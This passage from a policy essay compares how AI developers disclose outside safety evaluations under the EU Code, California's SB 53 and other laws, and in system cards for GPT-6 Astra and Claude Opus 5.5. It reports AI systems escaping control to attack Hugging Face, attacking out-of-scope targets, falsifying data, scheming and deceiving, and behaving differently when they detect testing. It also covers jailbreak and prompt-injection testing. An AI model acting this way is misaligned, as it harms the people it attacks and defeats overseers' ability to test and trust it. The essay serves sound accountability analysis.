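- if there were no evaluators, a justification based on one of the two exceptions

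A developer can include an evaluator's report without endorsing it, and evaluators are supposed to keep control over publishing their own findings. A regulator can therefore read a critical report in the evaluator's own words. Developers must also explain the choice, which almost none of the published reports surveyed by Staufer and colleagues did.

A developer that used the second exception would need to write something like this to satisfy the AI Office: "Two firms answered our 20-day public call. Neither had experience with biological risks, so we appointed no external evaluator and lowered our limit for acceptable risk." This disclosure is useful because an official can ask to see the call and the two applications.

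The public gets much less information. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers to publish a summarised version of the Model Report only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. This summary must describe the risk assessment results and safeguards at a high level, and developers can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary does not have to mention outside evaluators. For biological misuse, it might be enough to write, "We assessed the risk of biological misuse as acceptable, and we block dangerous requests."

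The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can request information, get access to models and have them recalled. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Neglecting the Code's rules on outsiders is not enough for a fine, because the Commission would have to find that the signatory breached the Act. Even so, the Act is the only instrument in the table under which a company could lose a large amount of money.

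### One clause in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its duties on outside input apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

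Each of those developers must publish a framework that describes how it approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and to assess the effectiveness of its safeguards. With each new model, or substantially modified version, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

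A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an attack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Many of the consultations that developers describe concern risks outside this definition. For example, OpenAI would not have breached this clause if it had left clinicians out of its update on distressed users.

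Law firms have summarised the disclosure requirement on third-party evaluators differently. ZwillGen says developers must disclose "whether third-party evaluators were involved", while Goodwin (2025) refers to "descriptions of third-party involvement". These are short client guides, so the wording may not reflect either firm's legal position, but a developer would have to write more to describe the involvement than to state whether there was any.

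| What the developer must state | Shortest statement if outsiders took part |
|---|---|
| Whether they were involved | "Third-party evaluators were involved." |
| A description of their involvement | "A security firm tested the model's hacking abilities." |
| The extent of their involvement | "Third-party evaluators ran one of our six risk assessments." |

The last row is closest to the statute. "Extent" is a matter of degree, so answering only "yes" seems insufficient. But the law doesn't specify a unit. A developer could give the number of firms, the hours they worked or the share of tests they ran, and would naturally prefer whichever looks best. It could also try answering "to a limited extent". If no outsiders took part, the developer could write "No third-party evaluators were involved" under every reading.

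The law doesn't define "third-party evaluator" either. METR would clearly count, and so might a contractor who runs the developer's own tests as instructed. The clause doesn't require a developer to name the evaluators, pass on their conclusions or disclose whether the developer could veto their reports.

Another part of the law may require companies to disclose some of that information. If an outside evaluation was one of the assessments in a company's framework, the company has to summarise the result. A company that commissions the same evaluation outside its framework could argue that it only has to disclose that an evaluator was involved.

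According to AGORA's copy, the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model could help build a weapon, but the developer disagrees and writes in its safety report only that "a third-party evaluator tested the model". That statement is true, but the Attorney General might still argue that it misleads readers by leaving out the evaluator's conclusion. The developer could reply that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which is a defence under the law. This ban is probably the best legal protection against a selective summary, but it could be used only in a fairly bad case.

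The rules on redaction are better than those in some assessors' contracts. A developer can redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. However, a developer that leaves an evaluator's criticism out of a summary has not redacted anything, so it doesn't have to disclose the omission.

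### What the law doesn't reach

Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model. Letting outsiders evaluate a model doesn't count as deployment, which is sensible because a company would otherwise have to publish its report before its assessors had begun work. Using a model only inside the company doesn't count either. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the summary doesn't have to mention outside evaluators and is exempt from public records requests. An embedded outside team could therefore spend months on a company's most capable internal model without SB 53 requiring the company to disclose it publicly.

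The worst incident of 2026 began during internal testing, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident, an omission that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, calls a mistake. The law's definitions help explain the gap. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

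The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic danger, but mainly when they speak to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list does not include outside assessors, so a safety researcher who told an evaluator about a broken monitor would need some other legal protection. The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers suggests that some researchers may need it.

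Large developers also have an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, because they must comply with what they write and can face a penalty if they don't. For example, one company might promise that two outside firms will test every new model for at least 20 working days, while a rival promises to use third parties "where appropriate". If both give a single firm one week to test a model, the first company has broken the law and the second almost certainly hasn't.

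In an early dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards. The group believed OpenAI's framework required them for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The group could make its complaint only because the framework's wording was specific enough for outsiders to compare with what OpenAI did.

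The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. An assessor whose work a company misdescribed could complain to the Attorney General but not sue. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the embarrassment of losing would probably hurt it more than the fine.

### One developer's answer

SB 53 lets developers put the required information in a system card, so Anthropic's system cards can serve as its transparency reports. The September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 is a good test of what the law's clause on third-party evaluators achieves.

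The executive summary contains the sentence about AI research that scored 1 out of 18 on the audit-card scale: "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." If the law requires developers to disclose only whether outsiders were involved, this sentence is enough for that assessment. If the law requires a description of their involvement, "external testing" barely provides one. If it requires the extent of their involvement, the sentence is insufficient because it doesn't state how much of the work outsiders did. The law applies to the whole document, so a fuller passage in the body of the card could supply what the summary lacks.

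Anthropic named METR and Frontier Design in its launch announcement, although even the strictest reading of the clause would not have required it to name anyone.

Elsewhere, the company's level of detail has little to do with the law. In June 2026, Anthropic gave a whole section to external red-teaming for prompt injection, though prompt injection would seldom be catastrophic as the statute defines it. It gave only one sentence to METR's testing for Mythos 5, which addressed a question central to Anthropic's own framework. Anthropic seems to write about outside work according to what its readers will find useful or reassuring, and the legal minimum is low enough that the company rarely has to think about it.

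### Audits, added and removed

California twice came close to requiring outside audits of AI developers. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly's privacy committee. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but it was not in the version Newsom signed in September 2025.

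The draft would eventually have required developers to involve third-party evaluators. The enacted clause does not, so a company can comply for years while answering "No third-party evaluators were involved."

California added two related bills in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. As proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors. A register can help readers look up the auditor behind a safety report only if the report names the auditor, so its value depends partly on the disclosure rules in other laws.

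Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires independent audits from 2028, two years earlier than California's abandoned draft would have. A developer could meet a duty to be audited while disclosing only that it had been independently audited. Even that would be more than SB 53 guarantees, because the audit would have to take place. How much the public learns will depend on whether it can read the auditor's conclusions and the criteria behind them.

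New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by California's SB 53. Developers will probably try to write one document for all three states. If so, that document will have to meet the strictest state's requirement on each point, and readers in California could benefit from an audit that only Illinois requires.

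Ziosi and her colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the federal government was still working through similar questions, and they hoped California's experience would inform federal policy. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, has not become law, so it does not bind developers.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". The case is partly about disclosure, but it doesn't depend on the duty to report third-party involvement.

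California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites two older laws in its heading: the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, although its safeguards were too weak to contain them. This allegation concerns what OpenAI said about its own work, not whether it described its outside evaluators accurately.

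The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of the framework that OpenAI publishes under SB 53, the same conduct might also break that law. The unfair competition claim could in principle rest on a breach of another statute, but the dispute would still be about safeguards.

Bonta may have had practical reasons to use the older laws. Under SB 53, he can seek a penalty. In this suit, he is also seeking court orders and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The penalties he is seeking are $2,500 per violation against each defendant. It would take 400 such violations to equal one maximum SB 53 penalty of $1 million, so the court orders are likely to matter more to OpenAI than the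 fines.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, nonetheless cited outside assessments in the company's defense, pointing to its "detailed technical and independent reports", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those independent reports include METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. Bonta is much more critical of the company's openness. His complaint says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, although it did admit to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

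No court has ruled on these allegations yet. If the case goes to trial, the court may have to consider what an independent report proves when the company had some control over its contents.

### Flexible wording or comparable reports

The main argument for flexible wording is that nobody knows which facts will matter in two years. A law written in 2023 might have required companies to disclose the number of red-teamers and the hours they spent prompting. By 2026, AI agents were doing much of that work, and it was more useful to know which internal systems an assessor could see and whether the model detected that it was being tested. A company could have complied fully with the 2023 law while telling readers very little.

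Ziosi and her colleagues call this an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench bad rules, and if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious risks. The authors therefore support an approach in which companies design their own risk management and publish evidence about it, while government bodies check the claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar view. It considers compulsory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. (The Carnegie group includes an employee of Transluce, which assesses AI models, and one author has since joined Anthropic. Neither fact makes the argument wrong.)

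Flexible wording may also encourage companies to use outsiders. If every outside test required a ten-page form, a developer might run fewer of them, especially small, optional ones.

Critics reply that SB 53 largely lacks verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without strong third-party verification, the state can enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the expert report that inspired the law, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and recalled how tobacco companies distorted public understanding. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague alignment. Ziosi and her colleagues partly agree with the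 critics, since they want California to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the company's own models attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers that already pay for careful outside testing have some reason to want a higher legal minimum, because it would raise costs for rivals that don't.

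If three developers choose different measures of "extent", readers cannot rank them by the amount of outside work involved. Suppose one reports that four outside firms took part, another reports 600 hours of outside testing, and the third reports that outsiders ran a quarter of its assessments. All three statements could describe the same amount of work, or the first developer's four firms might have spent a day each.

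In the law's opening findings, California's legislators say that developers' reporting is not consistent or sufficient and call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The duties that follow are mandatory, but the one on third-party evaluators is hardly standardised. The law encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures but does not require it.

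The argument for flexibility is strong when it comes to methods. Nobody should write into law how an assessor has to test for deception. It is much weaker for basic facts about the arrangement, which don't go out of date in the same way. Assessors will still have names, contracts and a limited number of days when today's tests are obsolete. California could keep its open clause and add five short questions: who the evaluators were, which version they examined, how many working days they had, whether the developer paid them, and whether it could block publication. A developer could answer all five in a few lines:

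> Harrow Labs tested the release version for 15 working days. We paid its fee and had no right to block its report.

These details would not help an attacker or a competitor much. They also would not show whether Harrow did good work, and a few companies might avoid outside testing to escape the questions. But those companies would then have to publish the sentence "No third-party evaluators were involved," which customers could judge for themselves.

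## Comparing disclosures between developers

Safety reports rarely show a customer choosing between two AI models which one outsiders tested more thoroughly, because developers disclose different facts about outside testing. The customer can't directly compare the results either, unless the tests were alike.

### Four conditions for a fair comparison

Readers can fairly compare two disclosures if:

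1. outsiders tested the same kind of object
2. they asked the same question
3. they had similar access and put in similar effort
4. both developers followed the same rule about what to report

A comparison that fails one of these conditions can mislead even if every figure in it is correct. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, which covers only one company's models, contains examples of the first three failures.

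A comparison between developers' models needs to specify which version of each was tested, because one model name can cover versions with different restrictions. For example, OpenAI gives vetted security specialists a less restricted form of GPT-6 Astra, called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that called for code proving that a vulnerability was exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% with its standard restrictions and 92% under Daybreak Blue. If outside testers found that a rival's model completed 40%, it would look about 17 times as capable of harm as the standard Astra, but less than half as capable as the Daybreak Blue version.

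Anthropic also releases one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has different ones. In July, Anthropic based part of its conclusion about the risks of Claude Opus 5 on its earlier assessment of another model, Fable 5. This sensibly avoids repeating work, but a reader counting outside tests could credit Opus 5 with tests that outsiders ran only on Fable 5.

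One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions. Astra answered 38 (63%) correctly. It refused or sidestepped so many others that OpenAI also published a second score, which counts those as successes to avoid underestimating the model. That score was 90%, or 54 questions, so Astra must have refused or sidestepped 16.

SecureBio leaves refused questions out altogether. If a model gets a questions right out of n and refuses r, the three possible scores are:

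- a / n, which treats a refusal as a wrong answer (63% here)
- (a + r) / n, which treats it as a right answer (90%)
- a / (n − r), which ignores it (86%)

OpenAI's warning level for this test is 80%, so Astra is below it under one rule and above it under the other two. Two developers with identical models could report scores 27 points apart by using different rules. OpenAI avoided this problem by publishing both of its scores, which any developer could do.

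Results attributed to the same assessor may not measure the same thing. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) of AISI's simulations, whereas AISI later reported 29.2% in its own post. The two figures presumably come from different sets of runs or different definitions of an attack.

**Similar access and effort.** Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened (heavily protected) targets, but OpenAI's own staff did. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, up to 64 helper agents and no advice. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. OpenAI doesn't state how long Irregular let Astra try, and the two teams may have used "hardened" differently. If one company had published only a result like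 Irregular's and a rival only a result like OpenAI's, the rival's model would have looked far more dangerous.

The number of attempts matters just as much. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models against attacks, estimated that prompt injection would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios if attackers had 15 attempts at each. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 0.6% chance. A developer that allowed one attempt per scenario could therefore report 0.6% for an equally vulnerable model.

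A fair comparison requires developers to follow the same rule for deciding which outside test results to publish. Selective publication makes favorable results more likely to appear than unfavorable ones. Suppose two developers each commission ten outside tests, and each gets three bad results. One publishes all ten results, while the other publishes its seven good results and one of the bad ones. Bad results then make up 30% of the first developer's published results and 12.5% of the second's, although their models did equally well.

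More generally, let b be the share of results that are unfavorable and q the share of those unfavorable results that the developer publishes. If the developer publishes all its favorable results, the unfavorable share that readers see is bq / (bq + 1 − b). Readers know this share but not b or q, so they can't tell a developer with few bad results from one that hides them. For example, a third company whose tests went badly one time in eight, and that published everything, would show the same unfavorable share as the second company.

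Developers could largely solve this by including a sentence such as "We commissioned ten outside assessments for this model and describe eight of them here." A company could still stop an awkward test early or leave it out of the count, but it would then be making a false statement that the assessor could recognise.

### Outside work in the Astra card

The table lists the main outside work that OpenAI describes in its Astra card, as updated to 29 September 2026. A dash means that OpenAI doesn't state the fact in the card, not that something wasn't done.

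| Assessor or adviser | Kind of input | Access | Time | Payment | Main finding | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Third-party evaluation of alignment and of how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning | Astra's raw reasoning | "Limited", without a figure | – | Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in simulations and has abilities that could help it evade monitoring | More research on monitoring |
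| Apollo Research | Third-party evaluation of deception and sabotage | Near-final version, with its reasoning visible for two days | Three days | – | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task | – |
| SecureBio | Third-party evaluation of biological abilities and safeguards | Versions with and without trained refusals; filters off for ability tests | – | – | With safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was meant to refuse | – |
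| Irregular | Third-party evaluation of hacking | Isolated test environments | – | – | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware | "Critical" rating for hacking, partly on this evidence |
| Gray Swan | Third-party evaluation of resistance to prompt injection | Version with safeguards on | – | – | Attackers would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, given 15 attempts at each | – |
| Four unnamed firms | External red-teaming | Test interface with feedback on which safeguard blocked a request | – | – | No jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria | Process for rapid fixes |
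| 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders, unnamed | Consultation | – | Two days | – | – | Clearer threat models and a longer list of possible safeguards |

The access column has more detail than one would expect from Staufer and colleagues' survey of older reports. For example, OpenAI explains that the four red-teaming firms could see which layer of the safeguards had stopped them, which ordinary customers can't see. OpenAI gives no payment terms for anyone and states a number of days in only two of the seven rows.

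OpenAI's card omits SecureBio's four days with Astra, which NPR reported, so a dash does not necessarily mean that no outside testing took place. Readers can look up AISI's and Irregular's own accounts of their tests, but they can't do so for the four unnamed firms, whose work OpenAI uses as evidence that Astra's safeguards are strong.

OpenAI deserves credit for including Apollo's doubts about its own results. Apollo found that Astra falsified data far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 36 of 100 runs. But Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested, including in about half of samples at its highest setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and only three days for the evaluation, low rates of bad behavior were not substantial evidence either way. Without that caveat, a table showing only the figure of 17 in 10,000 would have made the finding look reassuring.

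Apollo also had trouble making a like-for-like comparison between OpenAI's own models. It had been unable to see Sol's reasoning, so it compared how often Astra noticed the tests (41.1%) with the rate for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting (27.7%). These figures don't show whether Astra is more aware of tests than Sol, the model it replaced.

### OpenAI and Anthropic side by side

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 19 days after OpenAI released Astra. The table compares what Anthropic says about outside testing in the executive summary of its card with what OpenAI says in its safety overview of Astra. It would be unfair to compare Anthropic's short summary with the whole of OpenAI's card. The overview is a much closer match, and has the same seven points that open the card. A dash again means "not stated".

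| Field | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | – | – |
| Kind of input | External jailbreak testing | "External testing" related to AI research |
| Access | – | – |
| Time | – | – |
| Payment | – | – |
| Findings | Astra is much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to internal and external tests together | Results are consistent with Anthropic's view that the model is far from replacing its researchers |
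| Response | Unspecified "remediation" | – |

OpenAI and Anthropic both fill in two of the seven fields, the kind of input and the findings. These entries are enough for a reader to conclude that both companies used outsiders and were content with the results. A reader still can't tell which model did better, because OpenAI's outsiders tried to break safeguards while Anthropic's measured research ability.

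The overlap grows to at least three fields if the comparison includes the body of OpenAI's card and Anthropic's launch announcement, since both companies then name assessors. OpenAI names five organisations, and Anthropic names two, METR and Frontier Design. These counts are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because the number of names depends on how a company divides up the work.

The two companies' statements are most similar on jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that its four outside firms identified no jailbreaks that met its criteria, and Anthropic reports that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". These findings are not equivalent, because one concerns jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria and the other concerns critical-severity jailbreaks.

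OpenAI judged each jailbreak by how much forbidden behavior it unlocked and then by how much of the model's ability survived, because some jailbreaks get past the safeguards but leave the model confused. Anthropic counted only jailbreaks it graded critical on its own scale. OpenAI was describing work by four firms, while Anthropic doesn't make clear who searched for jailbreaks. Neither company gives the number of attempts in these passages.

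OpenAI's own red-teamers did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place. Unlike the outside testers, they could read Astra's reasoning and the internal rules for its safeguards. So "none" is true only of what the four firms found. If Anthropic's sentence covers both internal and external testing, it includes more testers than OpenAI's but may use a narrower definition of what counts as a finding.

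The comparison would be much better if one assessor ran the same test on both models with the same access. Gray Swan's set of 1,810 attacks would suit this, because the attacks already exist and a company's choice of wording couldn't affect the result. Before seeing the results, both companies would have to agree to publish them. Otherwise the company that did worse could keep its result private, and readers could again compare only what each developer chose to publish.

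### Grades for nine companies

Few readers have time to compare every developer's reports, so outside raters do some of the comparing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to governance. The institute collected evidence until 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven independent experts then gave grades from A+ to F in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the area results to get an overall score, on a scale where C+ is about 2.3 and A+ is 4.3.

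Outside testing falls within the area called risk assessment. Three of its six indicators concern outsiders:

- whether third parties check and criticize the developer's safety evaluations
- whether independent experts get meaningful access to the model before release
- whether the developer pays people who find flaws in how the model behaves

The other three cover tests that developers run themselves.

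| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Overall grade and score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- (0.87) | No |
| xAI | D- | D | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F (0.47) | No |
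| Mistral | F | F | F (0.33) | No |

The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI leads on risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its "diverse engagement with external testing", but gives it the same grade, C+, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other companies scored much lower, with Meta next at D+ and four companies failing.

The institute doesn't give a separate grade for external testing, and readers can't work one out. Each expert decided how much weight to give the six indicators. Even if they had all weighted internal and external testing equally, a C+ could mean an A+ for external testing and nearly an F for internal testing, or the reverse. The institute could fix this by publishing a grade for each group of three indicators.

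The survey goes further than most safety reports. The 2026 version asks companies about their financial ties to each outside evaluator, any role they have in the evaluator's governance, and whether the evaluator depends on them commercially. OpenAI's system card for Astra omits this kind of information. The institute published the answers alongside the grades, so a reader who wants to know who paid an evaluator may learn more from a company's survey response than from its system card.

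Four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey, including xAI, which had answered every earlier edition. Z.ai answered but still didn't get a good grade. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. An F could therefore mean that a company does little outside testing or that it doesn't disclose the testing it does.

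The evidence also predates Astra and Opus 5.5 by about three months. The grades describe how the companies behaved in the first half of 2026, so they do not apply to models released in September.

### Rating what companies promise

A safety framework is a company's published policy for managing severe risks from its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can challenge a specific score. Such challenges are harder with the *AI Safety Index* because its experts' individual grades are confidential.

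Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the AI company Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best current practice on every criterion. This is a fairer target because some company has already adopted each practice.

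| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for copying the best of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The largest gap is in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. A company without internal auditors may still be open to outside assessors, but if nobody inside has the job of challenging safety decisions, those assessors may be the only people who do.

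Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments. A company could therefore score well by promising third-party checks of every dangerous-capability test and never arranging them, while a company that brought in half a dozen assessors for each release could score badly because its framework didn't require it to. The second company's customers would be better off for now, but the company could stop using outside assessors at any time.

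The *AI Safety Index* gives companies one grade for risk assessment, based on tests they have carried out, and another for their safety framework, based mostly on published policies. The two count equally toward the overall grade. Anthropic got a B- for its framework and a C+ for its risk assessments, while Google DeepMind did slightly better on assessments than on its framework. For customers who care about outside testing, the risk assessment grade is the relevant one, because the overall grade also reflects matters such as watermarks and military contracts.

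(The frameworks column isn't purely about promises either. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- without having published a framework, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.)

Anthropic's framework scores highest in both ratings, but the ratings are not fully independent. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, produced the 2025 study. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators to grade frameworks and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, though the institute's experts did their own scoring. If SaferAI misread a policy, the error could affect both ratings.

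### Long reports and box-ticking

A developer with a low grade could object, with some justification, that rankings reward companies for writing more. Stelling and colleagues list as a limitation that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The Future of Life Institute can't give credit for work it doesn't know about, so a small company that describes excellent testing briefly could rank below a large one that describes mediocre testing at length.

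However, longer reports don't fill in the important fields as reliably as the objection assumes. In the Astra card, OpenAI includes dozens of charts and covers topics from eating disorders to protein design, but doesn't say what it paid any assessor or how much time most of them had. Companies can also answer the institute's survey without adding anything to their safety reports.

The objection holds against anyone who treats a ranking as a measure of how good the testing was. Raters could reduce the problem by asking the assessors whether they had enough time and access, since their answers don't depend on the length of the developer's report. But some assessors would need the developer's permission to reply.

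Standard formats could also encourage box-ticking. If the only question on a form is whether independent experts reviewed the model, a company can answer "yes" after one informal phone call. Readers then couldn't tell a weak review from a thorough one, and the company would have less reason to pay for a better review.

Free-form reports can be vague too. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. The better remedy is to ask developers for specific facts that someone else can check. A claim such as "we worked closely with independent experts" is too vague to disprove, but if OpenAI had written that Apollo had ten days with Astra, Apollo would have known it was false.

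If raters gave full marks for ten days of testing, developers would probably offer exactly ten days, even for models that needed thirty. Raters can avoid this by publishing the number of days instead of a score and letting readers decide whether it was enough.

A common format would also make it harder for developers to claim that a disclosure is impractical. OpenAI stated how many days Apollo had with Astra, so it would struggle to explain why it couldn't do the same for SecureBio.

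## Comparing disclosures over time

If a company mentions three outside firms in its safety report for one model and only one in its next report, it may have cut back on outside testing, but the number can also fall without a change in outside scrutiny. The firms may have merged, or the company may have moved two sets of findings to a separate document. It may have rewritten its safety framework so that it no longer reports on a risk the other firms still test. Or it may have started publishing a report for every small update, most of which need little new testing.

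A researcher who counted only the names of outside evaluators would mistake four name changes for four departures and four arrivals. The Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which OpenAI credited in its GPT-4 system card, is now METR. Pattern Labs, which tested GPT-5, is now Irregular. The British and American government institutes have both changed their names since 2024.

Developers also change which risks their frameworks track. OpenAI rated o1 on persuasion in December 2024, then removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. A reader comparing the o1 system card with later ones could mistake the missing rating for secrecy.

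It can also be unclear what counts as a new release. Anthropic released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and the other in October. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies also use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public launch. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Reporting that starts at each public launch misses that period of internal use.

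### Six releases

The table follows OpenAI and Anthropic through three releases each. It lists the main assessors, not everyone who helped.

| Release | Assessors named | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | METR, Apollo Research, UK and US institutes | The institutes tested a version of the model |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular (as Pattern Labs) | Early versions; safeguards on and off for hacking and biology; reasoning visible to several assessors |
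| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan | Varies by assessor; Apollo had a near-final version for three days and could see its reasoning for two |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | UK institute | Testing before release |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo Research, UK and US institutes | Apollo tested an early version |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR and Frontier Design, in the launch announcement | Not stated in the executive summary |

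OpenAI now describes outside testers' access in more detail than it did for o1. The o1 card left out the two institutes' results, and its phrase "a version" of the model could describe one quite different from the model customers got. For Astra, OpenAI says that Apollo had three days and describes what it could see. These details don't show whether Apollo's access improved. Three days would be much less time than before if Apollo had two weeks with GPT-5, but more if it had one day.

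METR is missing from the Astra row after appearing in the two before it. It had also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced. But METR was still examining OpenAI, first through its work on the company's monitoring system and the Hugging Face attack, and then through the November agreement for an embedded assessment. Someone tracking only system cards would see METR disappear from them just as it was getting deeper access. Still, readers of the Astra card have no METR evaluation to compare with the earlier ones.

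Apollo is absent from the Anthropic series for a different reason. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic published this advice and said it had largely fixed the problem before release. In February 2026, Apollo tried early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without new experiments, and there wasn't time for those. Anthropic reported this in the model's card. Apollo's withdrawal was informative because the same awareness could undermine other people's tests of the model.

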